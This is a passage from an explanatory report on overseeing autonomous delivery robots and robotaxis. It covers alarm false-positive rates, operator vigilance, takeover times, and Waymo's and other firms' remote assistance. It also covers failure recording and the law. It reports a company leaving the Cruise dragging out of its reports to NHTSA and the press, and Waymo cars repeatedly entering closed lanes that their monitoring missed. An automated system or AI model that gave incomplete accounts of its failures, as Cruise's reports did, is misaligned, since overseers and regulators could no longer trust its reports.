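An alarm could easily meet this limit and still be useless. A hundred robots that each complete three missions an hour would produce about three false alarms an hour, half the acceptable rate, but only one real alarm about every 34 hours. The hospital therefore needs to limit the share of alarms that are false as well as their number. One way to do this is to run an automatic second check before an alarm reaches anyone. If that check passes 99% of real alarms and only 1% of false ones, about half of the alarms that get through will be real.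 This works only if the two checks err independently, which they would not if both relied on the same encoder.

### Long watches

People are poor monitors when little happens, which matters if a hospital with unreliable alarms asks someone to watch the robots instead. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one-second steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three half-hours.

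Rare targets are also easier to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Reliable automation reduces attention further. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers flew a simple simulator by hand while an automated system handled engine faults, and they had to catch any fault the system missed. They caught 82% of these faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it was constant. Volunteers who only had to watch the engine system did much better, so the misses came from having other work at the same time, as anyone who supervises several robots does.

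These were laboratory tasks, most of them with students, and the percentages will not transfer to a hospital control room. They are more likely to overstate operators' performance than to understate it, because the volunteers saw a target every few minutes, whereas a fault that occurs in one mission in 10,000 might not appear during a whole week of shifts.

### Confusion about the mode

Even an attentive operator can misread a machine, because the same command can do different things in different modes. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods describe mode errors, in which someone takes an action that suits one mode while the system is in another. The risk grows when the automation changes mode without a command, for instance on reaching a target altitude.

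Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator in 1994. The pilots handled routine tasks well, but many had trouble telling which mode was active or what it would do next. When they had to abandon a take-off at low speed, most pulled the throttles back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, which could have pushed them forward again.

A mode error probably contributed to the crash of an Air Inter Airbus near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had most likely wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a mode in which 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as steep. The cockpit displayed the active mode, but the crew did not notice it.

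The delivery robot could cause the same confusion at a lift. Suppose an operator tells it to wait there so that a technician can inspect a wheel. The software treats every wait at a lift as a wait for the door, so the robot drives off when the door opens. The screen shows only "Waiting", which is true but doesn't show the operator what will end the wait. A more useful message would be "Waiting for lift, will move when door opens".

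### Time to take over

An operator who knows that something is wrong still needs time to regain control. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take over from an automated car. Drivers first responded after 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) told 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. Half of them needed more than 4.6 seconds, or more than 6.1 if they had been reading, and the slowest needed more than 25. Regaining full control takes longer than the first response. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

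Those drivers were sitting in the car, whereas a remote operator may first have to open the right video feed and work out where the robot is. Even if the operator responded in 2.7 seconds, the delivery robot would already have travelled 2.4 metres, which is too far if a trolley is one metre ahead. Only an automatic stop is fast enough, so the operator's job begins once the robot has stopped.

How many robots can one person serve? Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed an estimate in 2003, which they called fan-out. If a robot runs for a time $N$ without help and then needs attention for a time $I$, one person can serve

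$$\text{fan-out} = 1 + \frac{N}{I}$$

robots. With 20 minutes between requests and one minute for each, the answer is 21. The estimate assumes that requests arrive evenly spaced and that the operator spends no time on robots that have not asked for help. An operator who instead looked at 21 video feeds in turn, for two seconds each, would leave each robot unwatched for 40 seconds at a time, during which it could travel 36 metres.

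### How robotaxi companies use remote staff

Robotaxi companies mostly rely on remote staff to answer requests from their vehicles. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles about their remote staff, and their replies describe similar arrangements. The vehicle's software does the driving and requests information or advice when a situation is ambiguous. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of an unusual road closure, where Aurora's driverless trucks request advice and follow it only if the software finds a safe way to do so.

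At Waymo, a dispatch system sends each request to an available agent with the right certification. The agent might check whether the car is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle, and is then free to take another request. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and Waymo says in its letter that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that remote agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles, so nobody is assigned to watch a car between requests. About 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. They are more accurately described as "on call for" the robotaxis than as "overseeing" them, the word used in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Their actual workload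 is uncertain because some cars are parked, agents have different qualifications, and Waymo keeps its operator-to-vehicle ratios confidential.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The staffing figures give only an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. If 70 agents worked without rest and took 20 seconds per answer, they could give one answer for every 1.9 miles of the four million that Waymo's cars drive each week.

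The companies were more open about what staff can do and about the delay on the link.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph (used only in training so far) | median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | not disclosed |
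| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | No | not disclosed |

Network delay matters less for remote advice than Markey's office suggests. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. It treats the spread in these figures as a serious risk. A car at 30 mph travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would be a problem for someone steering it. But an adviser who needs several seconds to read and answer a question adds far more delay than the link does.

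### The companies' case

The companies argue that a remote person could not prevent a collision, so the vehicle must be safe without remote help. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers their requests, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars also look for a place to pull over if they lose the connection.

The research on long watches supports another part of their case, because an agent who answers one short question after another does not have to stare at an uneventful screen. Agents can still tire, and the companies handle fatigue very differently. May Mobility gives its staff ten minutes' rest for every 75 minutes worked, in shifts of under eight hours, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

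The need for help also seems to be falling. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, because its cars have become better at driving around them. (A share can fall without the total falling, and Motional does not give the total.)

Waymo's best evidence is its crash record. The company's own figures, reported by Nusca (2026) in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, show that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistants are acceptably safe in combination. The crash record measures that combination, so it is more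 persuasive than any argument about staffing, but it doesn't count dangerous behaviour that didn't end in a crash.

### Failures that trigger no request

Software that does not detect a problem will not request help. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs on six occasions and drove into freeway construction zones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles, which NHTSA warned might enter a closed zone and continue driving at speed.

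Waymo's remedy included better sign recognition, operational changes to identify possible entries into planned construction zones, and more scope for remote staff to assist a car inside one, according to NHTSA. Using the plans is sensible because a list of closures can alert staff even when the car's perception fails. But the remedy was not enough. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from driverless freeway driving after several cars entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused such trips in all its markets.

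Tesla's staff cannot choose to check on a vehicle; they connect only when software assigns them a request, according to the company's letter. A passenger can also call for help, but if the car is empty, detection depends on people in the street. In 2023, San Francisco's transport authority suspected that it heard of only a fraction of stranded robotaxis, since most reports came from late at night, when few people were about. The state regulator knew of such cases only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

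Even when an autonomous system requests help, the human operator may give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan, who replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

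Markey's office sees this as evidence against the companies' assurance that their software would reject unsafe advice. The criticism is fair for this kind of question. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it requested help with the bus because its own classification was uncertain, so it had little basis to overrule the answer. Two agents could answer such questions independently, and the car would stay stopped unless both said it could go. The office also asks whether a slow connection caused the error, which seems unlikely because the car was stationary and the bus's stop arms stayed out.

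Requests can also arrive all at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting and added to the congestion. If 1,000 cars sent a request in the same minute and each answer took 20 seconds, 70 agents would need nearly five minutes to clear the queue. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to the worst day. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. A hospital is likely to face a similar backlog when a fire alarm or a network restart stops every robot at once.

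### What a display can add

A status light tells people nearby whether a robot is driving, waiting or in need of help. But the software that controls the light can be wrong, so the robot with the loose cable would roll past the laboratory with a green light. The light can still reveal a crashed computer if it works like a watchdog and turns red when the software stops refreshing it. The cabinet also needs a button or a telephone number so that a nurse who sees the robot miss the door can tell someone.

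Alarm messages should describe the evidence in plain language and list the causes that haven't been ruled out. If a robot's wheels are turning but it isn't moving, a useful message would be: "The wheels are turning but the robot is not moving. The floor may be wet, or someone may be trapped underneath. Look underneath before moving the robot." If the message named only the wet floor, the most likely cause, the operator might reverse the robot and injure someone trapped under it.

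Some experiments support displaying how confident the automation is. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave 30 pilots in a simulator an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw its confidence updated continuously had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) found that drivers who could see an automated car's uncertainty took over faster when necessary, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. Both results depend on the displayed confidence matching how reliable the automation actually is. An inaccurate figure, like those of the AI models that Pathak and Krishna tested, could make an operator trust a wrong diagnosis.

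The display should also show the age of the data and blank the camera picture after, say, one second without a new frame. The operator then knows the view is missing instead of believing the corridor is clear.

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for autonomous systems, sets transparency levels from 0 to 5 for several groups of people. For users, level 1 requires documentation of how the system behaves, and level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3, a user can ask why the system has just done something and get an immediate explanation. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs.

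A high level of explanation helps operators with understanding more than with detection. If an operator asked the robot with the loose cable for an explanation, the robot would base its answer on the same wrong position estimate as the map. An independent source, such as the live camera picture, would help the operator more here than a clearer explanation from the robot.

### Legal duties

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including detecting and addressing "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, override or disregard it, bring the system to a safe stop, and remain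 aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

"Unexpected performance" is a broad phrase. It covers functional insufficiencies as well as broken parts. A robot whose staff see it only after it asks for help would fit this wording badly, unless a separate monitor could alert them. But the article gives no detection rate, response time or limit on false alarms, so a provider could claim to comply with a display that operators rarely notice. (It does not bind robotaxis directly, because the Act leaves road vehicles to separate legislation.)

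California's rules are narrower but easier to check. A 2024 state law provides for a remote human operator who can immobilise a driverless vehicle. Under the April 2026 regulations, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The regulations also set licensing and training standards for remote staff, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports. An inspector can time those calls, but judging whether oversight is "effective" requires first deciding what an overseer has to detect.

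### Is a person a sound last safeguard?

People who trust a human backup point out that a person can recognise failures no designer listed. A nurse doesn't need a fault model to see that a robot has missed a door. One of Cruise's remote staff described hearing the bumps as the car ran over the pedestrian. A person can also resolve in seconds an ambiguity that the robot's sensors can't, for example by looking under a cabinet.

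The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to an operator. The operator must then watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and take over with skills that have faded from lack of use. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a safety driver to watch for failures and take over. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her correctly. The driver had been looking at a phone and looked back at the road about one second before the car hit her.

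People can't be relied on to detect failures within seconds, and training is unlikely to change that. They are much more useful when the machine has already stopped and they have a clear question and enough time to answer it. When a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. Having the car stop and a person decide what it does next is a good division of labour, but it is not guaranteed. Waymo says in its letter that its software is designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from staff. A Cruise car dragged a woman while pulling over in this way.

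A hospital that relies on its operators to catch failures should measure how many they catch. Airports already do this by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that security screeners examine. During ordinary shifts, the hospital could play unannounced recordings of a robot missing its door and count how often the operator presses stop in time.

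## Recording failures, on one robot and across a fleet

A hospital must record failures before it can use them to test its operators. Recording a failure for later investigation has different requirements from detecting it in time to act. A monitor has about half a second to keep the delivery robot from hitting a trolley one metre ahead, and needs only a few measurements to do it. An investigator can take weeks but has only the data the robot stored, and nobody knows in advance which measurement will matter.

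A robot can be good at recording failures but bad at detecting them, or the reverse. The robot with the loose encoder cable raises no alarm at the laboratory door, but its camera frames can still show an investigator what happened. A robot that stops as soon as its bumper closes, and stores only the word "contact", detects the collision but leaves no evidence of what it hit.

### What a sufficient record holds

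A record is sufficient if an investigator can use it to tell apart causes that call for different remedies. For the delivery robot, the record must include more than sensor data.

| Contents | A question it can settle |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data (encoder pulses, lidar scans, camera frames) | Did the robot pass the laboratory door? |
| Processed data (measured speed, detected objects) | Did the detector miss a person who is visible in the frame? |
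| Estimates and choices (position, planned route, motor commands) | Why did the robot keep driving? |
| The monitor's own state (residuals, thresholds, time of the last check) | Was the monitor running? |
| Versions of the software, map and settings | Did the trouble begin with an update? |
| Time stamps from synchronised clocks | Did the operator press stop before or after the impact? |
| The operator's screen, messages and commands | What could the operator have known? |

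Recordings need both raw and processed data. Engineers can run an improved person detector on old camera frames, but not on an old list of detected objects. Rerunning the same software on the raw data may not reproduce its original output, because messages inside the robot arrive in a slightly different order each time.

The monitor's state matters because a log with no alarms could mean either that the monitor found a gap of only 3 centimetres between the encoder and lidar distances or that it had crashed. Storing that gap, called the residual, every second shows which happened. It also lets engineers try a new threshold on last month's missions before they rely on it.

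A robot's software version is easy to leave out of a failure record and hard to reconstruct later. Waymo began one update of its driverless cars on 16 June 2026 and finished on 29 June, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA. Anyone investigating how a car behaved during those two weeks would need to know which version it was running.

An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. After a week without correction, the robot's clock could be 12 seconds away from the operator's. The combined record might then show the operator pressing stop well before the robot hit a trolley, when the operator pressed it in response to the crash. Computers can synchronise their clocks over a network to within milliseconds, and each should log the corrections it makes.

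The operator's station should store the picture that appeared on the screen, as well as the one the robot sent. If the video link froze for ten seconds, the robot's own file would show a clear view of a patient whom the operator never saw. Recording the messages between robot and operator is as important as recording the pictures. In the Austin school bus case, the NTSB could locate the error precisely because it could quote both the car's question and the remote agent's wrong answer.

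### Storage and rolling buffers

The delivery robot works 16 hours a day. Its camera produces 30 colour images a second, and at 1,280 by 720 pixels with three bytes each, the uncompressed stream is

$$1{,}280 \times 720 \times 3 \times 30 \approx 83 \text{ million bytes per second.}$$

The other figures below are typical values for a small robot.

| Data | Bytes per second | Gigabytes per day |
|---|---|---|
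| Camera, uncompressed | 83,000,000 | 4,800 |
| Camera, compressed video | 500,000 | 29 |
| Lidar, 10 scans of 1,080 points | 43,000 | 2.5 |
| 200 internal values, 50 times a second | 40,000 | 2.3 |
| Wheel encoders, 100 readings | 1,600 | 0.1 |

Recordings total about 34 gigabytes a day with compressed video, so a one-terabyte drive holds a month of data, or nearly seven months without video.

Video compression discards the faint noise that distinguishes a live view of an empty corridor from a frozen one. To keep a record of the difference, the robot can store a 32-byte checksum of each frame before compressing it, which adds only about 1,000 bytes a second. A run of identical checksums shows that the image had stopped changing.

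The robot records to a rolling buffer, overwriting the oldest data when the drive is full. The time the buffer covers is the drive's capacity divided by the data rate, and it has to exceed the time people take to notice a failure and ask for the data. A laboratory will probably notice a missing specimen within hours, but an encoder cable can be loose for weeks before it causes trouble.

Thinning old data lets the buffer cover a longer period. If the robot keeps full video for a week and only one 50-kilobyte image per second from anything older, the same drive covers about the last three and a half months. At 0.9 m/s, the older record has one image every 90 centimetres, which is enough to show the robot passing a door but perhaps not how it clipped someone's heel.

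Sending all the data by radio would take 4.7 megabits per second for each robot, or 470 megabits per second for a fleet of 100. Most designs would therefore copy the bulk of the data when the robot docks, and would have to send anything urgent as a short clip.

### Recorders that wait for a trigger

Many recorders keep only a short window around an event. When a bumper switch closes, a monitor raises an alarm, or another trigger fires, the recorder protects perhaps 30 seconds of data before and after it from being overwritten. Ten such events a day take up 0.35 gigabytes, compared with 34 gigabytes for keeping the whole day's recording.

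However, a recorder of this kind misses the failures the robot did not detect, which are often the ones its designers most need to see. In the earlier example of 10,000 missions with 100 failures, the monitor catches 60, so the archive contains only those 60, each with its alarm. An engineer who estimated the monitor's detection rate from the archive would get 100%, because the 40 missed failures were never recorded.

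One remedy is to keep the records of some missions regardless of what happened in them. If the hospital saves one mission in 20 at random, it will keep two of the 40 missed failures on average. Two examples of an unknown failure are far more useful than another 60 of a known one, but somebody still has to examine the 500 saved missions to find them.

Software that runs after the mission can find errors that live checks missed, because it also has the data recorded later. When the robot with the loose cable leaves the plain corridor, its position estimate is five metres behind its true position. When the lidar next finds a recognisable corner, the estimate jumps forward by five metres. No check in the corridor could have caught the error, but the jump shows that the earlier estimate was wrong. It can trigger a save of the whole mission's data, provided the rolling buffer still holds it. A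 nurse's complaint or a report of a missing specimen should also trigger a save of the data for that trip.

Designers should choose the end of the recording window as carefully as its beginning. A recorder that stops a fixed time after an impact will miss any harm that occurs later.

### The Cruise clips

In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. The software engineer Dan Luu has published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, and they show what information the company had at each hour.

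| Time | What Cruise had or did |
|---|---|
| 9:29 pm | The crash. The car sends remote staff a three-second, low-resolution clip with sound. |
| 9:32 pm | The car sends a 14-second clip, which shows the collision but not the dragging. |
| 10:17 pm | Contractors reach the scene. One takes over 100 photos and videos and notes traces showing that the car moved after the impact. |
| 12:53 am | Cruise issues a press release about the Nissan's role. It does not mention the dragging. |
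| 1:30 am | The car is back at a Cruise building, and staff start to download its data. |
| 2:14 am | A 45-second video that includes the dragging is ready, but no employee gets a notification. |
| 3:45 am | An engineer tells colleagues that the car drove on by one or two car lengths, he believes with her underneath. |
| 6:00 am | The crisis management team discusses the dragging. |
| 6:28 am | Staff post the 45-second video in the company's emergency channel. |

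The car came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. A recording that ran until ten seconds after the impact would have shown everything, as would one required to continue until the car had stood still for a minute. The 14-second clip was too short, and it also did harm because it looked complete. Cruise's communications team drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her, not knowing this was wrong.

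Better clips would have removed only part of the delay. The engineer who raised the alarm at 3:45 worked from data at the remote assistance centre, not from the full video. That evidence had been available for six hours. During that time, about 200 people joined and left the emergency meeting, where participants had come to focus on rebutting press reports that the robotaxi caused the crash. The contractor's photos arrived late because someone told the contractor to bring in the phone instead of uploading the pictures as usual. The contractor thought this was to protect the injured woman's privacy.

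Sources disagree about whether anyone at Cruise knew sooner. Koopman concludes that the remote assistance contractors in Arizona seemed to know of the dragging almost at once, and that the crisis team in San Francisco then had to rediscover it. Quinn Emanuel's investigators found no employee who admitted to knowing that night. They learned of two remote workers' accounts only later, when one worker declined an interview and the other did not reply. Koopman's reading seems more likely, given what those workers had described seeing and hearing. Either way, Cruise had no reliable way to get information from the people who saw the failure to the people deciding how to respond.

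Cruise also left the dragging out of the one-day and ten-day reports it filed with NHTSA. The paralegal who submitted the second report had checked for updates, but nobody had told them to add the dragging. Cruise had planned to show regulators the full video without explaining it, but a poor internet connection seems to have disrupted playback in three of the meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, complained that it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

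### What the law requires

The rules on recording differ mainly in what starts the record.

| Rule | What it requires | What starts the record | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | A time-stamped list of events such as activation, requests to take over and emergency manoeuvres | The listed events | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 160 (crash recorders in cars) | Speed, braking and similar data for the five seconds before a crash, and the impact itself | A sudden change of speed, or a safety device such as an airbag | In force since September 2021 |
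| UN regulation on automated driving systems | On-board recording, and monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer in service | Safety-relevant occurrences | A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic logs, which providers keep for at least six months | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | August 2027 in the original Act for AI in products such as machines |
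| EU Regulation 2023/1230 (machinery) | Data on safety-related decisions for one year, and on software versions for five | Continuous for the systems it covers | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| NHTSA's standing general order (US) | A report of the crash | A crash the company knows about | Since June 2021, amended June 2025 |

A recording threshold designed for one kind of crash can miss another. Under Regulation 160, the recorder starts if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. When a car of 1,800 kg hits a person of 70 kg at 30 km/h, the impact slows it by only about 1.1 km/h. Emergency braking slows it by another 5.3 km/h in the same time, for a total of 6.4 km/h. The recorder may therefore store nothing unless the car has a device such as a pop-up bonnet, whose deployment also counts as a trigger. The delivery robot normally travels at 3.2 km/h, so driving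 into a wall at that speed would not trigger such a recorder either.

Regulation 157 requires a different record, a log of who was in control. It helps settle whether the car or the driver was responsible at a given moment. But its time stamps need to be accurate only to within one second, and the Cruise car paused for a twentieth of a second before it moved off again. The regulation also lists only detected collisions as events to record, so an undetected one leaves no entry of its own.

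The AI Act is broader. For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk. A learned component that performs a safety function in a machine can make the machine high-risk. Except for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, the Act does not list which signals to store or how often, so two providers could comply with very different records. A one-terabyte drive could hold the delivery robot's data, without video, for the six-month minimum. The date these requirements take effect may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it by up to a year.

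The machinery regulation comes closest to covering failures that nobody noticed. Its one-year rule applies to safety software in machines whose behaviour develops through learning, whether or not an alarm was raised. The regulation limits use of the data to showing authorities, on a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the regulation, so an injured patient would need another legal route to the same log.

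The American order covers crash reporting but not recorders. Since the 2025 amendment, companies have had five days to report the more serious crashes. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2026). The Cruise case shows that a prompt report can still omit the central fact. The order does not require companies to report near misses.

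### The ethical black box

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a more general remedy in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argue that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which continuously stores sensor data and the robot's internal state, including its decisions. They call it "ethical" because investigators could use it to establish why a robot acted as it did and who should be held responsible for the result. The comparison with aviation also implies that someone independent must read the recorder, since it does little for accountability if only the manufacturer can open it.

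Continuous recording solves most of the trigger problem, but it intrudes more on the people around the robot. A camera that runs for 16 hours a day in a hospital films patients in gowns and crying relatives, and a picture of someone outside an oncology ward can disclose a diagnosis. European law already makes a compromise between recording and privacy for cars, whose crash recorders may not store the part of the serial number that identifies the individual vehicle.

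Encrypting the hospital's video protects people better than blurring them before storage. Software can blur only the people it detects, so someone lying on the floor would stay recognisable if the detector missed them. Blurring can also remove evidence, for example of whether a patient had seen the robot coming. With encryption, the robot stores the full picture for a limited time, and a data protection officer outside the robotics team holds the key and releases it only for a named incident. Encoder, lidar and motor data reveal much less about people, so the hospital can keep them longer.

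The cost of storage is a weaker objection to recording than it seems, because a one-terabyte drive is cheap compared with a robot. Paying people to watch the recordings is expensive. A hundred robots produce 1,600 hours of video a day, which would take 200 people working eight-hour shifts to watch. Any affordable system must therefore leave most recordings unwatched and use software, random samples and complaints to choose which ones people watch.

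### What many records reveal

Engineers can use records from many robots to narrow down the cause of a fault in ways that one robot's record doesn't allow. If encoder and lidar distances diverge on one robot wherever it goes, its cable or tyre is probably at fault. If they diverge on 20 robots at the same lift door, the metal strip in the floor is a more likely cause. If they start to diverge on every robot on the same day, engineers should check the update installed the night before.

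A fleet also provides evidence faster. A fault that occurs in one mission in 10,000 would appear about once every seven months on a robot that runs 48 missions a day, but about every two days across a hundred such robots.

But what can a hospital conclude if nothing has gone wrong yet? Let $p$ be the chance of a failure on each trip. The chance of $n$ trips without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

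$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the statistical rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 trips without a failure, and 0.1% after 3,000. The rule assumes independent trips, unchanged conditions and an observer who would have noticed a failure. If a fleet has poor detection, even a large number of trips without a recorded failure is weak evidence that its failure rate is low.

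Detecting a change in a failure rate takes longer than most people expect. Suppose a software update may have doubled the rate of some failure, and the old rate is well known. If failures happen independently, their number over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare events. Over a distance that would produce ten failures on average at the old rate, the chance of seeing 16 or more is 4.9%, so 16 is a reasonable threshold for concluding that the rate has risen. If the rate has doubled, the average is 20, and the chance of reaching 16 is 84%. With a shorter distance, either false alarms or misses become more common.

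| Old rate of failure | Distance needed | Time for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| One per million miles | 10 million miles | 2.5 weeks |
| One per 10 million miles | 100 million miles | about 6 months |
| One per 100 million miles | 1 billion miles | nearly 5 years |

The last two rows cover the range of Cruise's estimate of how often a crash like the one in San Francisco could recur. Even an operator with a fleet as large as Waymo's, which the last column assumes, might need six months to five years to detect that such crashes had become twice as frequent, and about 20 people would have been hit by then. This delay is the best argument for counting harmless precursors, such as cars entering closed lanes or moving off too early. These happen much more often than injuries, so a change in their frequency shows up within weeks.

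### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's freeway trouble in 2026 tested this approach. The six entries into construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, were events of this kind because nobody was hurt. The company's Field Safety Committee began its review on 20 April, according to its filing with NHTSA. It restricted freeway driving until it put in place measures such as better awareness of planned closures.

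On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Their software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) recounts that the public learned of it from a passenger's video of a car speeding through cones and past police. The passenger could report only one car, and it took Waymo's records to show that seven had made the same mistake that day, which made a fault in the shared software far more likely than an isolated error.

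The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more data on 1 June and decided on 8 June to conduct a recall. According to the filing, the return to freeways began on 25 June, while press reports date the return of the service to late July.

Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, notes that there was no apparent action immediately after the first event on 11 April, and counts the sequence as the third failed quick fix. The school-bus recall supports his view. Waymo cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing lights would set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the software fix had worked, because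 most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

Waymo's cars also began entering closed freeway lanes again after a software change. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The car that tried to get around the police did so the next day on Highway 280.

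California's DMV imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment are present in these zones. It also noted that the new incidents followed the corrective actions taken after 18 May. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. The only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

Who noticed each failure first is only partly clear.

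| Failure | Earliest known observer |
|---|---|
| Phoenix, April | Waymo's safety committee, nine days after the first event |
| Bay Area, 18 May | A passenger, for one of the seven cars |
| Eight entries, 1 October to 6 November | Waymo, which listed them in its recall filing |
| Highway 101, 9 November | Not established |
| Highway 280, 10 November | The police officers, and a driver who filmed the car |

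The company's filings do not show whether it learned of the April and October events from its own monitoring or from a phone call. The cars' software did not treat a closed lane as a reason to stop in time. Outsiders were the first known observers of the two failures that attracted the most attention, and both happened in front of someone with a camera. An empty car has no passenger to film a failure. The car whose encounter with a flooded road on 20 April led to another recall was unoccupied, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

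Waymo responds that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, that it voluntarily paused freeway trips in its other markets, and that recalls are a standard part of refining its technology. It adds that its cars reduce the kinds of crashes that distracted and impaired drivers cause. The crash record supports that last claim, but it leaves out cases where a car enters a closed lane without hitting a worker, and the DMV is concerned about a car that does hit one.

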